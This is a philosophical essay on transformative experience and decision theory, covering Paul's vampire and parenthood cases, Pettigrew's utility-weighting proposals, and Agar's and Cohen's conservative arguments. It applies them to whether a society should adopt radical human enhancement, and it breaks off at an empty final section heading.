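# Caution or exploration when the value of a future way of life cannot be known before living it

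## The choice, and what cannot be known before living it

In philosophy, a transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and changes what she cares about most. Becoming a parent is the standard example. L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in her book *Transformative Experience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name surveys the debate that followed, much of which is about whether anyone can choose such an experience rationally.

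Whole societies may face the same kind of choice. Radical enhancement, which would improve human capacities far beyond what is now possible, might create ways of life that nobody can judge without living them. It might also change the values people would use to judge them. A society could keep its current way of life, adopt the new one, or postpone the decision, and philosophers have argued for each option. Most of those arguments started from the case of a single person, so the discussion begins there.

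In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul (2014) imagines having one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would change her permanently, giving her new senses, immortal strength and a need for blood, which could come from cows or chickens. All her friends, whose interests and lives were much like hers, have already accepted. They love it and say they would never go back. When she asks what it is like, they tell her that a mere human could not understand.

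Paul grants that the friends' testimony carries some information, but the friends now have the preferences of vampires. They would praise the bite just as warmly whether it had made their lives better by the standards they held as humans, or had made their lives worse by those standards and also changed the friends so that they no longer minded. Their reports are therefore decent evidence that a new vampire will be content, but poor evidence about which of these two things has happened. Paul (2019) raises the second possibility in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, where she wonders whether Dracula's kiss twists the desires of those who receive it.

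Besides the human's ignorance of what vampire life is like, two features of the offer make the choice harder. The bite is permanent, so she cannot try vampire life and return. The offer also comes only once, so she cannot watch her friends for twenty years before deciding. Paul notes in the *Précis* that people hardly deliberate over something new that they can easily undo; they skip it, or they try it and move on.

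### Two kinds of transformation

An experience is epistemically transformative when someone who has it learns what it is like and could not have learned this any other way. Paul's everyday example, from a talk published by the online magazine Edge, is the durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people find repulsive and others call the king of fruits. A traveller in Thailand who has eaten pineapple but never durian cannot choose between them for breakfast by which taste she prefers. Paul repeats some of other people's descriptions, such as eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, but the traveller cannot learn from them what durian will taste like to her.

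The philosophical model for this is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour and the eye, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson meant the story as an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, sets that dispute aside and uses Mary to make a more modest point: her earlier experience gives her no basis for predicting what seeing red will be like. Because Mary does not know how red will look to her, she also does not know whether it will delight or frighten her. Even if someone assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like.

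Unlike tasting a durian, a personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or her sense of self. Paul argues that having a first child is, for most people, both epistemically and personally transformative. A prospective parent cannot know what it will be like to love her child, partly because the character of that bond depends on a particular child who does not yet exist. On Paul's view, she cannot learn this by babysitting, which brings neither the attachment nor the hormonal changes. After the child arrives, she may care less about her career, or more about her child's welfare than her own.

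Parenthood is a contested example of a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that such a person may have had the relevant transformation earlier, so whether an experience is transformative depends on the person's history. The same entry concedes that drawing on similar experiences works least well for gaining or losing a whole sense, because the person may have nothing similar to draw on. Radical cognitive enhancement seems closer to gaining a new sense than to having a first child, though a mild improvement in memory would not be.

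The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as unresolved whether people who change in this way lose their grasp of what their earlier experiences were like. If they do, the vampires cannot compare the two lives either.

### The missing value

The usual account of rational choice tells a person to list the possible outcomes of each act, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. For an act A with n possible outcomes:

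EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if she does A, and v₁ is how good that outcome would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning, where a win pays $105 on top of the stake. The expected value of betting is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5, and not betting is worth 0, so she should bet.

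A prospective parent may have reasonable probabilities for a healthy child, lost sleep and a smaller bank balance. But she wants to compare what Paul calls the subjective value of the two lives, which is the worth a way of life has through what it is like to live it. She doesn't know that value for life as a parent. Paul likens her to someone asked for the utility of winning a lottery without being told the prize. People ordinarily get by with rough values when they choose, but Paul claims that the prospective parent cannot rationally assign a value with any accuracy at all, even though she might guess correctly.

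The standard rules for choice under ignorance, which decision theorists have studied for decades, work without probabilities but still require the chooser to know how good or bad the outcomes would be. Under maximin, she compares the worst outcome of each act and takes the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximax, she compares the best outcomes instead. Paul argues that listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the two ways an unknown food might taste does not solve the problem, because the chooser still needs to know how intense each would be. Whether a range of guesses could replace the missing value is an important point of dispute.

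Paul concludes that nobody can rationally choose to have a child on the basis of what it would be like. She also concludes, though people who quote the argument tend to forget this, that nobody can rationally choose to remain childless on that basis. A childless person knows what her present life is like, but she can't compare it with parenthood because she doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her. So the argument on its own gives no advantage to the familiar option.

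Paul's argument is also limited to choices that depend on lived value, and she accepts that other considerations can be strong enough to decide a choice. If a tourist board paid foreigners handsomely to taste Vegemite, a visitor could rationally accept without knowing how it tastes. She doubts that people deciding whether to have children usually have a consideration that decisive.

### Two sets of preferences

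Suppose someone did supply the missing number. Preference change would still make trouble, and the trouble is of another sort. In the Edge talk Paul describes a contented child-free woman who learns, from research and from every parent she asks, that once she had a child she would rate parenthood far above her old life. With numbers invented for illustration, her position might look like this:

| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
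|---|---|---|
| Rated by her present preferences | 8 | 3 |
| Rated by the preferences she would have as a parent | 4 | 9 |

Every cell in the decision table has a value, but the expected-value rule still gives two answers, because it takes one set of values as its input and she could use either of two. If she follows her present preferences, she stays as she is. If she follows the ones she would acquire, she should, as Paul describes it, replace her present self with another, which Paul regards as a kind of self-alienation.

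Neither row gives the right answer in every case. A post on the Oxford University Press blog imagines buying, while young, a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid at the age of eighty. It would be foolish to pay what the pass seems worth now. The post also imagines writing an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity, while expecting to drift to the political right with age. Here it seems wrong to give the later self's views full weight, because the present self abhors them. One could give future values less weight the more they differ from present ones, but a person who did so would never make a choice that changed her values much, even towards values she now regards as perfectly reasonable.

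### Big decisions before Paul

Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices before Paul did, in *Opting*, an essay in the 1984/85 yearbook of the Berlin Wissenschaftskolleg. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Her small decisions are between identical things, such as two candies from the same bowl, where a person has no reason to prefer one and simply picks. She called the big decisions opting. A person who opts changes her core beliefs and desires, would find it prohibitively hard to go back, and knows both when she decides. Afterwards, the life she turned down stays with her as a kind of shadow, and she measures the life she chose against it. Opting differs from drifting, in which a person goes through the same change in small steps without noticing that it is big, and from converting,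 in which she feels that she has no choice.

Ullmann-Margalit's central idea is the rationality base, the set of beliefs and desires by which a person's actions count as rational or not. In her account, opting exchanges one base for another. It changes how the opter assigns values and reads evidence, rather as a drawing flips from one figure to another, and she cannot foresee the result. This is more than revising a few probabilities and utilities, since a theorist could in principle calculate the effects of that from the old ones. The principles of rationality can stay the same, and the new person may still maximise expected value. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that the usual notion of rational choice, in the sense of optimal choice, does not extend to opting. She left open whether one can opt reasonably, but suggested trying to do so by breaking the leap into smaller, reversible steps where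 the situation permits.

Ullmann-Margalit's later version of the essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), includes the story of a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring like his friends who had them. He finally had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit responded to the question of whether he had chosen rightly by asking who was asking it, and on whose behalf anyone could answer.

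She restricted all this to personal life and excluded decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. In a note to the later essay, though, she observed that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population, so an institution can think about it differently from a bride. This is true of marriage because so many people have already married, but there is no such record for a change that no society has undergone.

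### A society with one decision to make

Imagine, then, a society that could give all its members a radical cognitive enhancement, once and for good. Nobody in it knows what enhanced life is like. Everyone has grounds to expect that enhanced people would care about different things, and no one who changes can change back. Unlike the vampire's offer, this one does not expire at midnight. The society has four options:

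- It can refuse for good, and bind its descendants to the refusal.
- It can adopt the enhancement now, for everyone.
- It can wait, with the decision still open.
- It can let a few members go first and see what becomes of them.

Refusing permanently and adopting now both risk lock-in, a state in which a society can no longer change its values or institutions in practice. The other two options have option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open. Economists call this quasi-option value when it comes from what the chooser expects to learn in the meantime. The most ambitious form of waiting is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices.

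Any one of several ordinary considerations could settle such a decision, as the tourist board's money settles the Vegemite case. The procedure might be dangerous, a rival society might adopt it first, or some members might refuse their consent. These considerations are separate from ignorance of lived value, and the narrower question here is whether that ignorance itself favours any of the four options.

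One way to test an answer is to compare two societies with the same offer and the same risks. The first knows that enhanced life would be worth about as much to live as its present life, while the second has no idea how much it would be worth. Any reason the second has to refuse, adopt, wait or run a trial that the first lacks comes from its ignorance.

Some people feel that the unknown is a reason for caution, while others feel that it is worth discovering. Paul advises choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. A society that waits without anyone living the new life may learn a great deal about its safety and side effects but still know no more about its value to those who live it, so waiting may not be as neutral as it looks. A trial does produce people who know that value, but their preferences will have changed, and the society will have to decide how to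 interpret their enthusiasm.

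## Whether an unimaginable future can still be given an expected value

Paul argues that people cannot assign a value to the new life in an expected-value calculation before living it. Many of her critics accept that nobody can know in advance what such a life is like, but they think it can still be assigned a value. The calculation requires only an estimate of how good the life would be, and a person may be able to get that from others. If a society could do the same for radical enhancement, it could calculate an expected value without being able to imagine enhanced life.

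Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make this point with the example of a mystery box, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Everyone who looks into the box has a positive experience, but no one can describe it. Someone who has heard this can rationally look inside, even though she has no idea what the experience will be like. The example shows that people can know the value of an experience without knowing its character. But she can take the reports at face value because nothing in the example suggests that looking into the box changes what people care about. If it did, their praise would be as hard to interpret as that of Paul's vampires.

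Other replies avoid the problem by changing what decision theory is for. Richard Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, imagines someone who takes an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would. If rain is likely and she hates getting wet, she has done what maximises her expected utility. She is therefore rational if decision theory assesses only acts, but not if it also assesses her reasoning. Paul's challenge concerns reasoning, since a prospective parent who cannot know her utilities might still happen to do what maximises them. Many economists treat utilities as only a summary of a person's preferences. Daniel Villiger's (2024) survey article *Transformative Experience* explains that, on this view, becoming a parent is rational as long as the parent's preferences are consistent. Neither view helps someone who is still trying to decide, because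 she needs the missing utilities or a substitute for them.

### Probabilities for one's own utilities

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015), treats a person's uncertainty about her own utilities like any other uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain gives a probability to each possible state of the world, rain and no rain. Likewise, someone who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent can give a probability to each possible amount. She can do this without imagining parenthood, because utilities are just numbers. She then looks for evidence about which number is hers, for instance by asking parents how much they value being parents.

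Pettigrew gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. Suppose he is certain that his application would succeed. He learns that 10% of parents assign being a parent a utility of 10, 60% assign it 3, and 30% assign it −12. If he takes those shares as his own probabilities, then:

EV(adopt) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8

He should apply if remaining childless is worth −2 to him on the same scale, but not if it is worth 0, even though 70% of parents value being parents. The answer depends heavily on how accurate the survey is. With the happiest group fixed at 10%, the expected value becomes positive once the unhappy group falls below about 25%, so an error of six percentage points would be enough to reverse the decision.

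These probabilities can come from testimony or from experience of similar things. Zimmerman and Ullman built a model of how people judge unfamiliar things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a yellow grape. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably expect a yellow one to taste much like them. If she has never eaten a grape, she can fall back on what she knows about other fruit. New experiences have a place in a taxonomy of experiences, and she predicts from the nearest ones she has had. Her predictions presumably get worse the further away those are, and for radical enhancement they may be very far away. The model also works best when the person herself stays the same. In a separate paper, McCoy and Ullman largely grant Paul's claims that a transformative experience can radically change people's preferences and that people cannot correctly predict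 how.

Villiger reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes about as well as their feelings about familiar ones. This is some evidence against the idea that transformative experiences pose a special obstacle to prediction, though people may still be bad at both kinds of forecast. The finding also covers only changes that people already undergo, because researchers can check a forecast only against the feelings of someone who went on to have the experience.

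### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew's second proposal deals with changing preferences. He calls the utilities a person has at one moment her local utilities. To evaluate a whole life, Pettigrew adds up the local utilities she would have at each moment of that life, giving each moment a weight:

U(life) = w₁u₁(life) + w₂u₂(life) + … + wₙuₙ(life)

Here u₁ is how much she values that life at the first moment, and w₁ is how much that moment's opinion counts.

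The child-free woman in the earlier example rates her present life at 8 and parenthood at 3, but would rate parenthood at 9 once she was a parent. If w is the total weight on her present preferences and 1 − w is the weight on the preferences she would have as a parent, parenthood is worth 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w. Staying child-free is worth 8 whatever the weights are, because her preferences would not change. With equal weights, parenthood scores 6 and she should stay child-free. Parenthood scores higher only if her present preferences get less than a sixth of the weight.

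The decision therefore depends on weights that the formula does not supply. Pettigrew considers having the decision-maker give more weight to selves whose values resemble her present ones, but worries that this would be chauvinistic about her current values. She might hope to choose the weights by asking which preferences she would prefer to have, but Pettigrew points out that those higher-order preferences can change too. She may now be glad that she values friends above family, but be glad of the reverse once she is a parent.

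### Paul's objections

Paul accepts that a person can set up the calculation Pettigrew's way, but objects to the evidence it uses. Because a prospective parent cannot imagine being a parent, she has to take her probabilities from other people's reports. Paul thinks this would alienate the parent from her decision, much as settling a moral question by adopting the majority's view would. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

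Pettigrew replies that the prospective parent uses the reports to find out about herself. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of parents assign a high utility to being a parent. She would stop relying on it if she learned that those parents had drastically different utilities from hers in every other part of life. Someone who only wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop. This seems a good answer to the charge of conformity, but it doesn't fully satisfy Paul. As Villiger explains, Paul would call the choice inauthentic even if the woman somehow knew the right utility, because she had not reached it by imagining the life. The dispute is then about whether a rational choice also has to be authentic in this sense. Someone can value authenticity highly without thinking that every inauthentic choice is irrational.

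Paul's objections to the weighted sum are harder to answer. She argues that it treats a person's future selves as third parties. A committee might combine its members' preferences this way, but the woman wants to know whether she can see the future parent as herself.

Paul also doubts that anyone can compare utilities across such different selves. If utilities only summarise preferences, doubling every number on the parent's scale changes none of her choices. But it turns her 9 into 18, which raises the equally weighted value of parenthood from 6 to 10.5 and reverses the decision. So before adding the numbers, the woman needs a reason to think one unit means the same for both selves. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but whether it succeeds is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Marcus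 Arvan reports Isaacs's stronger objection that Pettigrew averages utility functions whose average is mathematically ill defined.

The adoption survey has the same problem, because it pools numbers from different parents. People today can at least try to calibrate their scales with experiences they all know, such as toothache or a good night's sleep. Radically enhanced people might share fewer of these experiences with anyone alive now.

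### Whether the statistics apply to the chooser

Sarah Moss defends a different objection to relying on surveys. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who plans to decline one, or hasn't made up her mind, does not know that she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous. Moss calls the people who decline an epidural an "alternative reference class."

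Moss holds that a probability can be someone's reason for acting only if they know it, as they might know that a biased coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. When the stakes are high, knowing the probability requires ruling out that they belong to a relevant group for which it is different. A prospective parent can rarely do that, since adoptive parents, single parents and parents with little family support may all report different experiences.

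Pettigrew objects that this standard would also stop a doctor from relying on a trial in which a treatment cured 98% of patients and severely harmed 2%, because her patient might belong to a group that responds differently. Moss's problem is therefore not specific to transformative experiences. Pettigrew agrees that the man considering adoption should not simply copy the figures for all parents if, for example, he is unusually anxious and thinks that anxiety matters. Instead, the man should include his uncertainty about anxious parents in the calculation, which takes each reference class into account without ruling any out. With invented numbers, he might think it equally likely that anxious parents resemble parents in general or that 5% of them assign a utility of 10, 45% assign 3 and 50% assign −12. The second possibility has an expected value of −4.15, and averaging it with the original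 −0.8 gives about −2.5.

The man may not have enough evidence for a single set of probabilities. Suppose he can only say that the unhappy group makes up between 15% and 30% of parents, with the happiest group still at 10%. The expected value of adopting then ranges from 1.45 to −0.8. Pettigrew describes two rules for this situation. A liberal rule permits any act that comes out best on at least one of the admissible sets of probabilities, so the man may adopt or not. A conservative rule permits only an act that comes out best on all of them. Neither act does, so even this rule does not require him to stay as he is.

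### When nobody has made the change

A society considering the first radical enhancement has no survey to draw on. It can still assign probabilities to possible utilities, but it has little to base them on. Suppose its present life is worth 5, and it thinks enhanced life would be worth either 10 or 2. A planner who considers these equally likely gets an expected value of 6 and recommends adoption. A planner who gives the better outcome a probability of only 30% gets 4.4 and recommends refusal. If neither planner has evidence for her probabilities, the calculation makes their disagreement more precise but does not resolve it.

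A society considering radical enhancement could look to people who gained a new sense, or to societies that learned to write. Each comparison raises Moss's problem in its worst form, because no society has radically enhanced itself. Pettigrew's remedy of mixing reference classes does not help much, because it requires some background evidence about how the classes differ. The society may also fail to list the outcomes that turn out to matter most. Villiger notes that Steele and Stefánsson treat transformative experience as a case of awareness growth, in which people discover possibilities they had not considered.

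One suggestion is to give the unknown life a default value. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics attributes to Carr the view that a chooser should treat unknown subjective values as equivalent to outcomes she neither values nor disvalues. If such outcomes are worth 0, a society whose present life is worth 5 should refuse the new life, and one whose present life is worth −5 should adopt it. But a society could just as well expect the unknown life to be about as good as its present one, with equal chances of being better or worse, and then the options have equal expected value. Ignorance alone does not show which default is right, and starting from 0 gives a good present life an advantage.

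The society might still be able to choose rationally using what it does know, such as the effect of the enhancement on health or lifespan. Several philosophers, including Bykvist and Stefánsson, think that considerations other than lived value often suffice for a rational transformative choice. Reuter and Messerli found empirically that lived value played only a minor role in people's decisions, although this does not show how much it should count. Villiger defends Paul's opposing claim that the unknown lived value could always outweigh the known considerations. If he is right, the known benefits of enhancement can't justify adopting it, nor can the known drawbacks justify refusing it, because living with it might be terrible or wonderful.

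### Lyreskog and McKeown's argument

The most direct application of Paul's work to enhancement comes from Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*. By a rational choice they mean one that serves the chooser's own values and preferences. Their argument has three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the chooser considers enough relevant information.
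2. By definition, a person cannot get enough information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Human enhancements can be transformative experiences or can lead to them.

They conclude that in some cases nobody can rationally choose to be enhanced, even in principle.

They support the first premise with a game show in which a contestant wants to win as much money as possible. She must choose between an orange, fluffy box that makes a vague noise and a purple, shiny box that makes a loud one. These details give her no reason to prefer either box. For the third premise, they point out that researchers have studied extensively what it is like to lose a limb, but no human has ever had an IQ of 500.

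The second premise is the weakest, as their own game show illustrates. They say that if the host tells the contestant that purple boxes always contain the larger prize, she has enough information to choose purple. She still hasn't looked inside. Similarly, an experience that nobody can imagine beforehand may have a good track record. It may be true by definition that no one can know what an experience is like without having it, but the claim that no one can have enough evidence about its value needs a separate argument.

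Lyreskog and McKeown discuss astronauts, many of whom say that seeing the Earth from space profoundly changed their outlook. They observe that earlier astronauts' reports reduced later astronauts' uncertainty without making the experience any less transformative for them. This seems to support the distinction between knowing what an experience is like and having evidence about its value. The reports also vary, as Moss would expect. Buzz Aldrin, for example, came back from the Moon without a sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years.

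Their argument is therefore strongest for the first people to be enhanced, who would have no track record to consult, and for changes so deep that nobody could interpret the reports of those who had undergone them. They allow that someone could rationally choose enhancement to explore new states of mind or to join a group that had already changed. They also doubt that governments should prohibit transformative enhancements, since people are free to become parents, which is also transformative. They suggest giving people who want to enhance themselves a network of others to help them decide.

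### Whether refusing fails too

Paul's argument counts against staying childless as much as against having a child, and someone could make the same objection to refusing enhancement. Lyreskog and McKeown reply in a footnote that a person who refuses knows what her present life involves and how she feels about it, so she can rationally pursue it. They grant that there may be an argument that she also needs to know what the alternative involves, but say that someone would have to make that argument.

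Most of that argument comes from their own account of rational choice, which adopts the usual rule of maximising expected value. Suppose the game show replaces the orange box with a glass one containing $100, and the contestant has no idea how much is in the purple box. She knows what the glass box would give her but not whether the purple one would give her more, so she can't justify taking the glass box as the choice with the highest expected value. By that standard, refusing enhancement fails as a rational choice for the same reason as accepting it.

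She could also justify taking the $100 because it is enough for what she needs, such as a train ticket home. A society whose present life is good enough could refuse enhancement in the same way, without claiming that enhanced life would be worse. A society in misery could not give this reason. Knowledge of one's present life can also be a reason to leave it. McKinnon, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a trans person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide can rationally choose to transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like. Villiger generalises the point in *A rational route to transformative decisions*. He argues that people always know at least the general shape of the range of possible utilities, and that this, together with what they know about the familiar option, can make a choice rational. He uses the approach to defend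 both gender transition and staying childfree.

An option is not rationally choosable, in Lyreskog and McKeown's sense, when the chooser lacks the information to justify it by her own values. She rationally ought to refuse it when she has good reason to think that another option is better. An argument from ignorance can show that an option is not rationally choosable. It needs a further premise to show that she ought to refuse it, such as that people should leave things as they are unless they can justify a change. Some philosophers argue for refusal on other grounds. Nicholas Agar, for example, thinks that radical enhancement would replace valuable experiences with less valuable ones, so he is claiming to know something about its value.

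An undefined comparison is also different from a tie. Someone indifferent between two cans of the same soup will take whichever is a cent cheaper. If a society were indifferent between ordinary and enhanced life, a payment of $100 to each member would lead it to adopt the enhancement. If it has no idea how the two compare, the payment should make almost no difference. It would also be strange to settle an irreversible decision about everyone's life by tossing a coin, though that is a sensible way to choose between the cans.

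### What maximin adds

Maximin might seem to justify refusing a future whose value is unknown, because it compares only the worst outcomes and needs no probabilities. In Pettigrew's adoption example, the worst outcome of adopting is worth −12 and remaining childless is worth 0, so under maximin the man should not adopt. The answer would be the same even if only one parent in a million were that unhappy.

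In a simple example, two societies each have a present life worth 100. One knows that enhanced life would also be worth 100, while the other thinks it could be worth anything from 20 to 180, with every value equally likely. Enhanced life has an expected value of 100 for both, so by that standard each society faces a tie. For the second society, maximin favors refusing because the worst outcome, 20, is below 100, while maximax favors adopting because the best outcome, 180, is above it. Ignorance therefore affects the decision only in combination with an attitude to good and bad extremes. The same would be true of a familiar gamble with outcomes between 20 and 180, so being unable to imagine the outcomes has no separate effect.

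Maximin still needs a value for the worst outcome, which this example sets at 20. But utilities can be any real number, so a society that could not rule any of them out would have no worst case to compare. If it assumed that anything unfamiliar might be unboundedly bad, it would also have to refuse to try durian.

The society must also consider the worst outcome of refusing enhancement, because fixing the value of present life at 100 assumed that nothing would go wrong with it. Persson and Savulescu, whose work Lyreskog and McKeown discuss, argue that humanity needs moral enhancement to prevent its own demise. If they are right, the worst outcome of refusing is extinction. If enhancement would remove that danger, the society should adopt it under maximin, unless enhanced life could be worse than extinction.

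## The case for keeping what people value now

If a society knows what radical enhancement would destroy, it can refuse enhancement for that reason, without appealing to its ignorance of enhanced life or to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts modest improvements to human abilities but rejects radical ones, makes this argument. He claims to know that radically enhanced people would stop caring about much of what matters to them now, though he does not claim to know what their lives would be like to live.

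### Agar's argument

A review of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives examples of the changes he opposes, such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years, or thinking a thousand times faster than any human can. Some of his objections are moral. The one that matters most here is prudential, meaning that it concerns what is good for the person who changes. It uses the idea of transformative change, which Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, define as change that significantly alters the value a person places on her experiences or achievements. Unlike Paul's argument, Agar's would work equally well if everyone knew what enhanced life was like. It runs roughly as follows:

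1. Radical enhancement would greatly change how people value their experiences and achievements, including their relationships.
2. After the change, most people would no longer care about many of the things they now care about most.
3. Whether a change is good for someone depends on the values she has when she decides, even if she would have different values afterwards.
4. By most people's present values, losing those things would be worse than missing the benefits of radical enhancement.
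5. So most people have strong reason to refuse it, even if they would later be glad to have accepted.

Agar illustrates the priority of present values with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping humans. The resulting pod people keep their victims' memories but feel no love or ambition. They cooperate well, prefer their new lives, and want above all to convert everyone else. Davies (2016) reports in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar thinks there is nothing objectively bad about being a pod person, but that a human would still make a mistake by becoming one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards. The pod people are easier to interpret than Paul's vampires because someone who has watched the film knows that the aliens take away love, so she can set the pod people's enthusiasm aside.

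In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's ten children and destroy his wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Unlike the new animals, the new children do not make up for the ones he lost, even if they are just as good in every way. Agar and McDonald count relationships with other people among the things that enhancement threatens, and they conclude that the possibility of losing them gives almost everyone a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement. But while Job presumably still loves the children who died, an enhanced woman who had lost interest in her husband might not feel that she had lost anything. Agar therefore needs the claim that the love she has before enhancement settles what is good for her.

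Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, compares adults with children to argue that a future self can sometimes, but not always, overrule a present one. Parents should not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive her reasons, because her adult self will be better informed and might reject the choice. But Agar thinks the adult self has this authority only because most children want to grow up. An adult who does not expect to become radically enhanced can ignore an imaginary enhanced self who considers her marriage, or her lifelong love of Jane Austen, worthless.

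Agar adds that people who do expect radical enhancement should judge their current choices by what their enhanced selves would know. This makes the comparison less helpful to someone who is still deciding. If she plans to refuse, she should judge by her present values, which support refusing, but if she plans to accept, she should judge by her future values, which will probably support accepting. Since the values she should use depend on what she already plans to do, Agar needs a separate reason to give present values priority while she is undecided, perhaps just that she has no other values to decide with.

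In Pettigrew's weighted sum, Agar's view amounts to giving present preferences a weight of 1. The child-free woman would then stay child-free. A woman who longed for a child would have one, although motherhood would change her values too. So Agar can accept many changes of values, provided they aren't bad by the person's present values.

### Values for humans and values for one person

Agar claims that enhanced experiences would be less valuable to humans. He sees nothing objectively inferior about chimpanzees or posthumans (the radically enhanced successors of humans), but he thinks his own values make it wrong for him to become either. He calls such values species-relative because they give humans reasons that members of another species might not have.

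Agar judges an enhancement by two ideals. Under the objective ideal, it is valuable to the extent that it makes someone better at a task that serves her interests. Under the anthropocentric ideal, its value also depends on what using the capacity is worth in itself to a human. He draws on Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between goods external to an activity, such as the prize money in chess, and goods internal to it. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that power on a chip in her brain would win more prizes, but Agar thinks she would miss what Kasparov gained from developing his talent over many years. He also thinks people can imagine themselves achieving even exceptional human feats, but find it much harder to imagine achieving feats beyond the human range. An enhancement can therefore rate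 very highly under the objective ideal but poorly under the anthropocentric one.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is unconvinced, arguing that a chess player with a chip might still have room for ingenuity and that people too clever for today's mathematics could presumably find harder problems. This is a fair reply about chess and mathematics, but it is less persuasive about marriage, because a person who finds her husband dull cannot fix that by looking for a harder challenge.

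Davies thinks Agar's argument works better without the appeal to species. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are human, but she still has reason to resist the change, or at least to make her later capitalist ambitions harder to satisfy. Conversely, someone who has always hated emotions might not lose much by becoming a pod person. Whether someone has reason to resist a change seems to depend on how important the values she would lose are to her. For example, humans in general want companionship, but someone committed to her partner wants it with him, and would not leave because another man offered more of it.

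Replacing human values with personal ones makes the argument more plausible but narrows its conclusion. Agar can no longer claim that everyone has the same reason to refuse, because people differ in what they love and in how much they like who they are. A society would have to find out how many of its members would regret the loss, and how strongly.

### Cohen's bias towards what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when one could replace it with something more valuable. This view, evaluative conservatism, does not require conservative politics. If someone could destroy a beautiful statue and make a slightly more beautiful one from the same marble, an evaluative conservative has a reason to leave the statue alone. The view also gives a reason to doubt that gaining better relationships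 through enhancement would be enough to justify losing present ones.

Cohen gives two main grounds for the bias. A person can value something as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value it contains, as a collector might cherish an old manuscript. She can also value it because of its special relation to her, as when a child keeps a worn toy. Cohen also considers, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

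Cohen does not put a number on the bias, but a made-up example shows how it could work. Suppose the existing statue is worth 100 and the conservative adds a bonus of 10 because it already exists. She would replace it with a statue worth 115 but not with one worth 105. Ralf Bader's review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the bias as non-absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen's refusal to say how far people should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Cohen's view therefore allows people to replace valuable things, but it does not settle whether the benefits of radical enhancement would be large enough to outweigh the bias.

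Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, turn Cohen's remarks into an argument against enhancement and assess it. The argument is that because humans are themselves valuable, there may be a reason to preserve human nature as it is, even if changing it would be an improvement. Pugh and colleagues find no sweeping objection to enhancement in this, because some enhancements would preserve valuable features of human beings. A drug that kept an old woman's memory from fading might do so. They do think Cohen's view could put plausible limits on how people enhance themselves.

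Conservatism would also break the tie for the two societies whose present life and enhanced life had the same expected value. Both would refuse enhancement, because existing things get a bonus. The society that knows exactly what enhanced life is worth has the same conservative reason to refuse as the one that has no idea. That reason comes from valuable things already existing, and ignorance of what enhanced life is worth does not strengthen it.

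### How much people would stop caring

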